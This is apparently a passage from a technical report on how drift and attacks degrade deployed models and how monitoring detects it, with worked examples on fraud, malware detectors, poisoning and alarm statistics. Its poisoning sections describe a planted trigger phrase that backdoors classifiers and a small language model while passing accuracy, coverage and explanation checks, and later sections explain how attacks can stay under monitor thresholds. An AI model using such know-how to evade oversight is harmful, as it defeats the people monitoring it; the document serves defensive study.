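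There are bigger reasons to doubt the result. Both models had an AUC of 1.0000 before the attack, and nobody predicts consumer defaults perfectly. Baviskar attributes this to how separable the sampled data are. More likely, some inputs recorded what happened after the loan went bad, in which case the models were not predicting default in advance, as a lender needs. Each group also had its own model, so the difference between the groups may come from the models or the amount of training data rather than the economy. A lender would usually carry one model from the calm period into the stressed one. The United States also had no recession in 2014 or 2015, so "stress" here means a volatile stock market. The study is a reason to run the four-cell test on credit models, but it is poor evidence of what the test would find.

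### Attackers who cause the drift

Unlike in the cases so far, the shift and the attack often have the same cause, because people who want a different answer from a model change the inputs they give it. Computer scientists study this as *strategic classification*. In the usual set-up, the model's owner chooses a rule, and people who know the rule change their inputs whenever the gain outweighs the effort or expense.

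Suppose a successful fraud brings the ring $200, each point of disguise costs $10, and the model flags payments that score 70 or more. The ring will pay for up to 20 points of disguise, so any fraud that would otherwise score below 90 gets through. If the bank lowers the threshold to 50, only frauds that would otherwise score below 70 get through, and the old threshold would have missed those even without disguise. But the bank now also blocks every honest payment that scores between 50 and 70. If the ring then halves the cost of disguise, it will pay for up to 40 points, and frauds that would otherwise score below 90 get through again.

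Some changes people make in response to a rule are real improvements. A borrower who pays off a credit card to get a better score is a safer borrower, so the relation between the inputs and the right answer holds. Disguise breaks that relation and so causes concept drift, as with the fraud ring's small donations to charity. The drift also affects the kinds of purchases the ring used to make. If the ring has stopped buying electronics, electronics purchases are now safer than the model predicts, and a larger share of the ones it blocks are honest.

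This makes the four-cell test harder to apply to live data, because the bank never observes the attack without the drift it causes. If the bank attributes the same frauds to both changed conditions and attackers, it counts the loss twice. One sensible convention is to record drift that the bank can trace to an attacker as part of the attack, and to keep the row for changed conditions for changes that would have happened anyway.

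### Twelve years of Android malware

The longest records of models facing both kinds of change come from programs that detect malicious Android apps. Ordinary apps change as phones and programming tools do, and criminals change theirs to avoid detection.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* that much of the success that had made malware detection look almost solved for years came from how researchers split their data. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two well-known detectors using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware found. The detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when apps from all years were randomly divided between the training and test sets, but only 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on 2014 and tested on the next two years. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random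 split lets a detector learn from relatives of the apps it is tested on.

The share of malware in the test matters just as much. With 90% malware in both sets, the weaker detector scored 0.96 even in the test that respected time order, but a program that called every app malware would have scored 0.95.

To summarise ageing in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the *area under time* (AUT), which averages the score over N successive periods:

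AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2

where f(k) is the score in period k and the sum runs from the first period to the last but one. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6, and so does a steady 0.6, so the number needs a graph beside it. A third detector, based on deep learning, had the best AUT over two years at 0.64, although one of the older detectors did better for the first few months. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even retrained detectors may not stay consistent.

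In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) cover a much longer period, with 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained six types of model on apps from 2013. Using features read from an app's files without running it, the models had average F1 scores of 89% to 92% on apps from 2014, 39% to 44% on those from 2016 and 2017, and 28% to 36% on those from 2018 to 2025. Adding data on how the app behaves when it runs and how its code is structured raised one model's average score on the 2018 to 2025 apps from 36% to 48%. That gain is uncertain because the scores varied widely from year to year.

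On the 2018–2025 apps, the models using the same file-based features still had an AUC of 80% to 85%, so they usually ranked malware above harmless apps even though their classifications had become poor. Part of the fall in F1 may therefore come from an alert threshold that no longer suits the scores. Adjusting the threshold is much easier than repairing the model.

Retraining helped, but not enough to stop the decline. With 400 newly labelled apps a month, the better of two published methods scored 96% on apps from 2014, 87% on those from 2016–2017 and 71% on those from 2018–2025. The other method fell to 21% on the same data with the same number of labels.

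It is unclear how much of this drift malware authors caused. *LAMDA* (2025), a similar collection, calls their adaptive strategies the most significant cause, ahead of changes in Android and in developers' habits. But Kamol and colleagues measured changes since 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more than malware, above all in the structure of their code.

These claims are compatible, because a small change aimed at the detector can do more damage than a large unrelated one. The data probably also miss some of what attackers did. Kamol and colleagues labeled apps using antivirus programs, counting an app as harmless if none flagged it and as malware if at least four did. Malware that every program missed was therefore labeled harmless, and apps with one to three flags were discarded. They also dropped any app their analysis tools could not process. *LAMDA* gives the example of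 SoumniBot, a trojan that scrambles one of its own files to defeat such tools, and apps like it are the most likely to be missing.

None of these benchmarks measures an interaction, because none holds the attackers fixed while everything else changes. They compare only the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right one. That comparison is still enough to show that a company can't leave a malware detector alone for long.

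### Retraining on data that attackers have touched

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but it also exposes the model to *data poisoning*, in which attackers plant examples in the training data so that the model learns something useful to them.

Retraining often on recent data makes it easier for a fraud ring to poison a bank's model. If a ring can place 2,000 misleading payments in a month, they make up 0.2% of a training set of that month's one million payments, but only about 0.017% of a set covering the whole year. Frauds can also be mislabelled without any deliberate poisoning. If confirming a fraud takes ten days and the bank retrains every week, treating unconfirmed payments as honest, the newest frauds enter the training set with the wrong label. The model then learns to treat the ring's donations as honest. Frequent retraining can end a bypass that nobody has noticed, but with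 labels like these it can also make the bypass permanent.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, staged a poisoning attack on a model that predicts from the text of a Telegram message whether readers will forward it widely. They used 30,066 messages from eleven channels that report on war. Their attacker added a rare phrase to some of the widely forwarded messages in the training set, then to ordinary messages once the model was in use. The unpoisoned model misclassified 28% of those ordinary messages as likely to spread. This rose to 66% when 15% of the widely forwarded training messages carried the phrase, and to 88% when 80% did. The 66% result is more worrying because few attackers could control 80% of a class of training data.

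The usual checks did not reveal the problem. Accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89% because those data also contained the phrase, which made the task easier. Conformal coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, stayed at about its 90% target. Shakhovska and colleagues also prove more generally that if a cue never occurs in the test data, a model that responds to it and one that ignores it can give identical answers on every test, so no measure based on those answers can distinguish them.

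They also propose checking the model's explanations by comparing how heavily it relies on each feature with a reference from a sound model. In the attack, the distance between the two rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attacker gained control. But their limit for a trustworthy explanation is 0.20, so the fully poisoned model would still have passed.

### Which stresses compounded

The same paper is one of the few that deliberately combine stresses. It considers drift, scarce training data, contaminated data, and degraded resources such as a smaller model or less memory. It defines a model's *competence envelope* as the range of conditions in which both its predictions and its explanations remain reliable. The experiments used the Telegram messages, 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate, and a standard breast-cancer dataset.

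The paper reports error or accuracy for each combination, so the interaction formula can be applied to its most extreme conditions. In the table, scarcity means training on 300 examples instead of 4,000, or on 40 instead of 350 for the cancer data. Drift means training a model in January and testing it in May (Telegram), or training it in 2019 and testing it in 2023 (Reddit). Contamination means flipping 30% of the training labels at random.

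| Data and second stress | Neither | Scarcity alone | Second stress alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, drift | 13.3% | 27.6% | 33.7% | 39.0% | −9.0 points |
| Reddit, drift | 15.1% | 32.8% | 34.1% | 42.3% | −9.5 points |
| Telegram, contamination | 20.9% | 29.8% | 32.9% | 38.4% | −3.4 points |
| Reddit, contamination | 24.4% | 34.1% | 36.6% | 44.4% | −1.9 points |
| Breast cancer, contamination | 5.7% | 11.1% | 21.7% | 30.9% | +3.8 points |

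Shakhovska and colleagues estimated how scarcity and contamination interact by fitting one interaction term to all the combinations they had tried, not just the extremes. They concluded that the effects of the two stresses are roughly additive in all three datasets, but the uncertainty for the cancer data is wide enough to include a sizeable interaction in either direction.

When drift and scarcity were combined, the error was clearly smaller than adding their separate effects would predict. Much of this is a ceiling effect. The Telegram and Reddit tasks have two equally common answers, so guessing gives 50% errors, and adding the effects would have predicted 48% for Telegram. The baseline may also contribute. With 4,000 clean training messages, the Telegram model made 13.3% errors in one experiment and 20.9% in the other. If 13.3% is too low, for instance because some test messages were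 also in the training set, the real interaction is closer to zero. It would be −3.6 points using the second experiment's figures for the two conditions without drift.

The loss of certified conditions did compound. With 4,000 training messages, the January model passed both of the paper's checks. Drift to May made it fail the check on predictions, and cutting the training set to 300 made it fail the check on explanations. Since the envelope includes only conditions where the model passes both checks, it shrinks quickly under combined stress even when the errors only add up. That is a reason for caution about where to use a model, but it does not increase the expected number of errors. The two stresses affect different checks partly because the explanation score comes from the model's learned weights, which stay the same whichever month's messages the model is given.

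There is less evidence on the effects of limited resources. Removing 85% of a model's weights and calibrating it on only 20 cases reduced coverage to 84%. The paper describes the combined effect as additive in its text but as compounding in a figure caption.

Shakhovska and colleagues did not test drift and contamination together, although that combination is the closest to an attack under changing conditions. The random label flips they used as contamination are also a weak substitute for an attack, because an attacker chooses which labels to change.

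### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from models that turn a fixed list of features into one score. Some of the reasoning also applies to language models, especially those guarded by a separate classifier. For example, if a classifier looks for instructions hidden in web pages, more of those instructions could score close enough to its threshold on unfamiliar pages for an attacker to get them past it. The effect sizes do not carry over, because people are unlikely to run a language model from 2013 on today's documents, and language models' broad training may make some shifts milder than they are for a malware detector.

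Shakhovska and colleagues included one small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapted to the Telegram task. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 59% over five months of drift. In a separate test, planting a phrase in 20% of one class of training messages raised the attacker's success rate from 39% to 99%, while coverage on clean data hardly changed. They ran each level of poisoning only once, and their check on explanations did not reveal the planted phrase. They did not test the poisoned model on data from later months. Testing whether drift makes the attack more effective would require a weaker attack, because a 99% success rate has almost no room to rise.

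Anthropic ran coding tests of Claude Opus 5 in July and September 2026, before and after a classifier began handing requests to an older model. These come close to supplying the two cells of the four-cell test that involve an attack. The success rate in the two cells without an attack is zero, so the interaction equals the rise in the older attacker's success rate, 2.1 points. But Anthropic did not design the tests to isolate the effect of the handovers, and something else may have changed between them.

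None of the studies discussed here measured a language model's errors in all four cells. In a fairly simple design, testers would keep one version of an agent fixed and give it the same kinds of task with familiar documents and with unfamiliar ones, such as emails in a language the original tests left out. They would run each set with and without injected instructions and count every failed task, including those where the agent resisted the attack but did not finish the user's work. With error rates like those in the bank's table, they would need about 4,200 cases in each cell for an interaction of 2 points to equal two standard deviations. They would also have to let the attackers practise separately on each set of documents, because attacks developed only on the familiar ones may work poorly on the others, which would make the agent look safer under changed conditions than it is.

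## How monitoring changes the risk

The harm from a lasting rise in a model's error rate depends on how long the model keeps running before somebody notices the problem and repairs it. Monitoring shortens that time, so it lowers residual risk but leaves inherent risk as it was. If each rise is sudden and lasts until the repair,

excess errors a year = episodes a year × decisions a day × rise in error rate × (detection delay + repair time)

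Suppose a company's model makes 20,000 decisions a day, and four times a year something raises its error rate from 2% to 5%. Each day at the higher rate adds 600 errors. If the company takes 30 days to detect each change and two days to repair it, the model makes 76,800 excess errors a year. If the company detects each change in three days instead, the model makes 12,000. Faster detection does not reduce the other 146,000 errors a year that the model makes at its ordinary 2% rate.

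Faster repair removes a larger share of the excess errors when detection is fast. Cutting repair time from two days to one prevents 2,400 errors a year at either detection speed, which is 3% of the excess with slow detection and 20% with fast detection.

The effect of monitoring differs for other error patterns. If each episode ended by itself after ten days, the model would make 24,000 excess errors a year, and a monitor with a 30-day delay would prevent none of them. If the error rate instead rose by 0.1 percentage points a day, total excess errors would grow with the square of the episode's length. A 32-day episode would add about 10,000 errors and a 16-day episode about 2,600, so halving the length would prevent about three-quarters of the excess errors.

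### Cumulative-sum charts

A company that compares each week's error rate with a fixed limit ignores the weeks before. Three slightly bad weeks in a row may all stay under the limit, although together they are good evidence of a change. The *cumulative-sum chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds such evidence up. For the model above, it could work like this:

1. Start with a score of zero.
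2. After each checked answer, add 1 if the answer was wrong, then subtract 1/30 whether it was wrong or not.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, such as 6.

The 1/30 subtracted for each checked answer, or about 3.3%, lies between the normal error rate and the rate the company wants to detect. At a 2% error rate, 100 checked answers add an average of 2 to the score and subtract 3.3, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 5%, they add an average of 5 and subtract 3.3, so the score climbs.

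The threshold determines the trade-off between false alarms and delay. The table gives approximate averages, assuming the company checks 100 randomly chosen answers a day and learns immediately which were wrong.

| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 weeks | 1.9 days |
| 6 | 1 year | 3.1 days |
| 8 | 7 years | 4.3 days |

Each step up in the threshold adds a little over a day to the delay but makes false alarms about seven times rarer. A threshold of 6 gives roughly the three-day delay in the example. If the company took ten days to learn whether an answer was right, the delay would be 13 days and the yearly excess about 36,000 errors. Checking 200 answers a day would halve the three-day delay but would not shorten the ten-day wait, and it would double the frequency of false alarms.

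A chart designed for one size of change can be slow to detect a smaller one. If the error rate rose only to 3%, the score would still tend to fall, and an alarm would take about three weeks.

### Tests that remain valid however often somebody looks

A cumulative-sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. A *sequential test* can limit the chance of ever raising one. Ordinary statistical tests do not, because their false-alarm rate applies to a single test of a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. If the analyst repeats the test as data come in and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm keeps growing.

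Using simulated data, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed that an ordinary confidence bound set to a 10% false-alarm rate kept to that rate when they looked once, but quickly exceeded it when they looked repeatedly. They used a different kind of bound, one version of which relies on betting.

A company can monitor a model by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the model's mistakes. Each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's money by 2.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If the model's error rate is 2%, the bet is fair, since 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.95/0.98 = 1. A gambler who makes fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. A company that raises an alarm at $20 therefore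 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks the total after every answer. If the error rate is 5% from the start, the alarm comes after about 200 checked answers on average.

A company rarely knows its model's normal error rate exactly, so Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two bounds:

1. Before deployment, test the model on labelled cases and compute an upper bound on its normal error rate.
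2. As labels for live cases arrive, compute a lower bound on the live error rate that is valid at every moment at once.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any kind of distribution shift, including concept drift, as long as the cases are independent.

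The tolerance allows the company to ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, overlaid with zigzags or moved out of place. Only the moved digits consistently set off the alarm, although they arguably look the least damaged to a person. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently caused a significant loss of coverage in the model's prediction sets.

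These tests can be slow to detect a rise in errors after a model has worked well for a long time. After 10,000 answers at a 2% error rate, the gambler has almost nothing left and would need about 7,500 answers at 5% to get back to $1. Tests of the average error rate since deployment have the same weakness. If a model runs for 300 days at 2% and then jumps to 5%, its average takes another 150 days to reach 3%.

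A cumulative-sum chart avoids the problem by never letting the score fall below zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar remedy: starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This remedy no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. With δ = 0.01% and 100 checked answers a day, that is at least 100 days.

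### Alarm load

Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a company that runs many tests. With 200 models, ten tests a day on each and a 1% false-alarm rate per test, the company gets 20 false alarms a day. If each model also has four harmful changes a year and each change sets off one alarm, there are about 2.2 real alarms a day, so about 90% of alarms are false. At half an hour each, investigating them all takes about 11 hours a day.

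*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring and lists alert fatigue among the main problems that practitioners report. Engineers who see too many false alarms may start to ignore alerts or switch them off, which makes the real detection delay much longer than the company calculated.

The company could set stricter thresholds to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one every five days. On the cumulative-sum chart above, that would add nearly three days to the detection delay, which would mean about 6,800 more errors a year for each model like the one in the example.

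*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches from a fixed census dataset. The table shows how many of the 30 days had a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2, averaged over five runs.

| Cases in each daily batch | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

Sampling noise explains the first row. With ten bins and 50 cases, the expected PSI of an unchanged variable is about 0.18. The dataset has 14 variables, so at least one would exceed 0.2 almost every day. For 100 cases, the same reasoning predicts about seven days with an alarm, but there were 29. Rare categories that leave bins empty probably account for much of the difference. If so, the safe batch size will vary between datasets.

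Singh's other results are less reliable. Singh concludes that a *Bonferroni correction*, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, greatly reduces false alarms from three other detectors. But the paper's tables show the same counts with and without the correction at every batch size.

### Monitoring with few labels

Labels are often expensive because a person has to check each answer. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) supplement a small number of labels with a second model's judgements of the unlabelled cases. They use the real labels to correct the second model's mistakes.

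Suppose the second model flags 3.0% of a large number of unlabelled answers as wrong. On a smaller random sample that people have checked, it flags 3.4%, but 5.0% are actually wrong. It therefore underestimates the error rate by 1.6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 3.0% + 1.6% = 4.6%. The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a better second model makes it more precise. Zhang and colleagues also adjust how much weight the second model gets, using only past data so that the guarantee against false alarms still holds.

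The experiments compared the new method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which uses only labelled cases. At each step, both methods received one labelled case, and the new method also received 15 unlabelled ones. In the image experiment, noise gradually made the pictures harder to classify. In the language-model experiment, harder questions began at step 200.

| Test | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with the second model | Alarm with labels alone |
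|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The second model shortened the delay between passing the limit and the alarm by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second, a useful but modest gain. The language-model alarm still came about 300 steps after the harder questions arrived, and so required about 300 human labels. The average time to an alarm was 450 steps with GPT-4.1 as the second model and 509 with a small Qwen model.

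These experiments used a loose limit on false alarms, allowing up to a 25% chance of ever raising one. In a separate check on the language-model task, the measured rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. A stricter limit would lengthen the detection delay. In Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the chance of a false alarm from the live data. Lowering δ from 20% to 1% therefore nearly triples the delay if nothing else changes. The formula also implies that giving too much weight to a poor second model can make detection slower than using the labels alone.

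### Monitoring without labels

Without labels, a company has to infer a model's errors indirectly. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict which cases the first one will get wrong. They raise an alarm when the share of cases with a high predicted error grows too much. The second model can be fairly inaccurate as long as it usually ranks cases with larger errors above those with smaller ones.

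One test of the method used US census data. Models trained to predict income in one state in 2014 were applied to data from other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. In four other datasets with artificial shifts, it detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The census test counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

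A fast monitor that misses half the harmful changes can still be useful alongside a slower one. If the company in the example detected 48% of changes within three days using the fast monitor and found the rest from labels after 30 days, its average detection delay would be about 17 days. Its excess errors would fall from 76,800 to about 45,700 a year.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring method that uses a model's own uncertainty in place of a second model. The method is meant for models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data while in use. This adjustment can go badly wrong and leave a model giving the same answer to everything. In tests on photographs, the method raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps when severe noise was added, and raised none when the photographs were unaltered. It also detected a model that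 had collapsed into giving one answer.

In Zhang and colleagues' image test, however, this method raised no alarm. The noise was milder and the model did not adapt, and Schirmer and colleagues had found that an assumption behind their guarantee was harder to satisfy for models that do not adapt. The assumption is, roughly, that the monitor will not start flagging many more good answers as bad when conditions change. Nobody can check this without labels. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where detecting a problem late does much more harm than a false alarm.

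*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models as the warning sign and reports few false alarms under harmless shifts, including on hospital data. But no method that works without labels can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### After the alarm

Repair can take longer than detection because an alarm seldom shows what caused it. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shopping site where the data fed to a model suddenly show fewer visits from younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older customers has temporarily changed the proportions, the engineers should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, they should retrain the model. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, they need to repair the data feed. To tell these causes apart,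 they need records of campaigns, software changes and errors in the data feed, which companies often leave scattered across chat messages and personal notes.

Retraining automatically after every alarm avoids investigating the cause but can make the model worse if the data are corrupt. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that retrains only when there are enough labels and clear evidence of a decline, and otherwise alerts staff. Each retrained model first handles only part of the traffic, and if it performs worse than the old version, the old version replaces it.

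A cautious retraining policy with a trial stage was expected never to do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but the results on 13 data streams did not support that prediction. When retraining cost little, policies with frequent retraining did better. When retraining cost only as much as a single error, removing the trial stage improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining costs, the cautious policy did better on four streams than periodic retraining, retraining after every alarm, or doing nothing, but only within certain ranges of cost. A company therefore needs to estimate what retraining costs before it can choose a policy.

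### Late labels and small groups

Label delay can matter more than anything else in a monitoring system. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health model that handles 300 cases a day, with an alarm that sounds when precision drops by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps of 1.7 days each. With labels a month or a year late, it never sounded, but the simulation lasted only about 33 days, so an alarm based on month-old labels might have sounded soon afterward. However, the paper describes a delay of a year as the most realistic for mental-health outcomes.

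Some faults can be detected without labels. Sadeghian and colleagues time measures that need labels separately from those that use only the inputs. If a data feed starts sending blank values, input measures can show the fault immediately, even if the labels arrive much later.

Averages can also hide a failure in a small group of cases. Suppose 2% of the company's decisions concern one group, and that group's error rate jumps from 2% to 30%. The group has 112 extra errors a day, but the overall error rate rises only to 2.56%. The cumulative-sum chart with a threshold of 6 would take about two months to raise an alarm, and by then the group would have had more than 6,000 extra errors.

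A separate chart for the group would raise an alarm after about 22 of its cases. Random checks of 100 decisions a day include only two from this group, so the alarm would take 11 days. If the company checked 20 a day from the group, it would take about one day. But every additional chart adds false alarms, and 50 charts with one false alarm a year each would produce about one a week.

### Interventions that change the outcomes

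A model's warnings can change the outcomes later used as labels. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the cases. Only 20 of the flagged patients are then recorded as having sepsis, so the model's precision appears to be 20% when it would have been 40% without treatment. If the hospital finds a better treatment, the model will seem to get worse, and a monitor based on these records may raise an alarm. Retraining on these records could be dangerous, because the new model may rate patients with early signs of sepsis as low-risk.

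One remedy is to take no action on a small random share of flagged cases. The invented bank from the first section flags about 5,900 payments a month under the tested conditions, and could let 1% of them through to learn which were honest. Those 59 payments would include about nine fraudulent ones and cost the bank about $1,800, but 59 labels a month are enough to detect only a large change. A hospital can't ethically withhold treatment to improve its statistics, but it can first run a new model without showing doctors the scores, as Mass General Brigham did. Once doctors start to act on the scores, the hospital can record when treatment began and analyse treated patients separately, although treated and untreated patients will also differ in other ways.

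### Attacks that do not change the statistics

Any monitor reduces thousands of cases to a few numbers. An attack that leaves those numbers in their usual range will not set off an alarm, however sensitive the monitor is to other changes. Some attacks are too small to detect, even if the attacker has no skill. If 20 of a day's 20,000 cases are fraudulent and the model gets all of them wrong, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. A skilled attacker may also imitate ordinary cases. The poisoned Telegram model from the previous section passed the usual checks on accuracy and coverage.

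The statistical guarantees described above offer little protection against attacks because they limit only how often a monitor raises false alarms, not how often it misses an attack. Label-free methods are especially vulnerable because they rely on a model's assessment of its own inputs, which an attacker is trying to make wrong.

Random checks by people are harder to evade because attackers can't predict which cases will be checked, but they are slow to catch rare attacks. If staff check 100 of 20,000 decisions a day, and 20 of the 20,000 are part of an attack, they will come across one about every ten days and still have to recognise it. Reports from victims and other companies may arrive sooner.

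### Human review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting individual outputs in real time from the slower work of looking for patterns across many outputs. Drift monitoring is the slower kind. In real-time correction, a person checks an output before it takes effect and can prevent an error that a drift alarm would reveal only afterward.

Psychologists who study *signal detection* describe reviewers of a model's answers by how often they reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. More training or better information can improve both rates. Reviewers who require stronger evidence before overruling the model reject fewer right answers, but they also miss more of the model's errors.

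Suppose the company's reviewers can check 500 of the model's 20,000 daily decisions. A "ready" reviewer overrules 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A "reluctant" reviewer, equally good at telling the two apart, overrules 56% and 1%. The table shows how many errors each type of reviewer removes per day, minus the errors they introduce, when the model's error rate is 5%. In the second row, the company selects cases in which the model is uncertain, and 30% of those are wrong.

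| Cases reviewed | Wrong answers among the 500 | Ready reviewer | Reluctant reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | −4 | +9 |
| Selected for uncertainty | 150 | +103 | +81 |

On random cases, the ready reviewer fixes 20 errors but introduces 24. If missing an error is as harmful as introducing one, review helps only when the share of wrong answers exceeds F/(H + F), where H is the share of wrong answers the reviewer overrules and F is the share of right ones. For the ready reviewer, that threshold is 5.9%. The company should therefore select cases for correction, but it also needs random ones to measure the error rate, because selection by uncertainty will miss answers that are confidently wrong.

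Even in the best case in the table, reviewers remove only about a tenth of the model's 1,000 daily errors, because they see 2.5% of its decisions. Review capacity also runs short when the company most needs it. If an attack raises the number of uncertain cases from 400 a day to 2,000, the queue grows by 1,500 a day and reaches 10,500 after a week. The company then has to delay decisions or let them through unreviewed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, with people held responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

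### Checking more often or using the model less widely

When harmful changes become more frequent, checking more often is worthwhile as long as detection delay causes much of the harm. Suppose a check costs $200, reliably shows whether the error rate has risen, and gives its result at once. If the company checks every T days, the average delay is T/2. In the original example, each day of delay adds 2,400 errors a year, which at $5 an error cost $12,000. The cheapest interval is

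T = √(2 × 365 × 200 / 12,000) ≈ 3.5 days

When exposure rises to four times as many episodes, the company should check only twice as often, about every 1.7 days.

More checks cannot reduce repair time or label delay. Suppose the company will tolerate 10,000 excess errors a year. With four episodes a year, each taking two days to repair, it can meet that limit by detecting each change within about 2.2 days. With ten episodes, the model makes 12,000 excess errors during repairs alone, so even instant detection would not be enough. The company then has to repair faster, make the model less susceptible or use it for fewer decisions. The same applies if time-to-bypass is so short that attackers find a new weakness soon after each repair.

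Narrowing the deployment works best when the errors are concentrated. With ten episodes a year and a three-day delay, the excess is 30,000 errors a year. If a fifth of decisions account for four-fifths of that excess, removing them cuts it to 6,000. But those decisions would number 4,000 a day, and reviewers can examine only 500, so the company may have to stop offering the service in those cases. It also has to identify those cases, which it cannot do from an overall error rate.

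When errors could cause severe and irreversible harm, preventing any excess errors may matter more than limiting their number. A drift alarm comes only after errors have begun, so if one wrong answer could kill a patient, checking for drift every hour instead of every day does not help the first patient affected. The hospital has to keep the model out of those decisions or have somebody check every answer before anyone acts on it.

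## Combining the measurements into one risk estimate

A company that has measured its model's live conditions, its attackers and the changes in its error rate can combine the results in two ways. It can convert them into money, or another unit of harm, and add up the expected losses. Or it can rate each result on a scale and combine the ratings into a score. A score needs much less data, but a score of 0.76 does not predict any particular loss, so errors in it are harder to discover.

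### Adding up expected losses

Suppose fraud at the invented bank stays at three times its tested level. With the model working as it did in testing, the bank expects to lose $84,925 a month. Attackers take 20 days on average to find a bypass, the bank takes 11 days to close it, and an open bypass costs an extra $180,000 a month. The total expected loss is

$84,925 + (11/31) × $180,000 ≈ $149,000 a month

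The $180,000 already includes the loss from the fall in the catch rate, so the estimate adds no separate charge for performance volatility. The bank also has to price the bypass at the current level of fraud. Before fraud tripled, the same fall in the catch rate would have cost $60,000 a month, and using that figure would make the total about $43,000 too low.

The bank can use its own records to work out how uncertain this estimate is. If the 20-day average comes from only four bypasses, and bypasses arrive at random, the true average could plausibly be from 9 to 73 days. That puts the expected loss between about $108,000 and $183,000 a month.

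A bank with a new model has no record of bypasses, though, and some harms, such as discrimination or a leak of personal data, are hard to price. Scoring frameworks fill these gaps with ratings.

### How CORTEX builds its score

Muhammad and colleagues, who work at universities in Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, designed CORTEX to score 29 groups of AI failure, from prompt injection to missing audit trails. It has five layers:

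1. Rate the likelihood L and the impact I of a failure from 0 to 5, and convert them into a number U between 0 and 1.
2. Rate how sensitive the context is (C) and which tier of governance applies (G).
3. Rate the technical surface (T), which covers drift, security weaknesses, bias and how hard the model is to explain.
4. Rate environmental exposure (E), in CORTEX's narrow sense of reach and sensitivity of setting, and residual risk (R), which here is a rating from 0 to 1 and not an amount of harm.
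5. Vary the inputs at random to see how far the score moves.

With the settings that Muhammad and colleagues use in their demonstration, the formulas are

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

Prompt injection has a likelihood rating of 5 and an impact rating of 4, so U = 1 − e^(−2.4) = 0.909. The table shows the score calculation for a public chat assistant.

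| Input | Rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, likelihood and impact | 0.909 | 0.35 | 0.318 |
| C, context | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| G, governance tier | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.113 |
| T, technical surface | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| E, environmental exposure | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| R, residual risk | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.756 |

CORTEX labels scores from 0.70 to 0.84 "High" and anything from 0.85 up "Critical".

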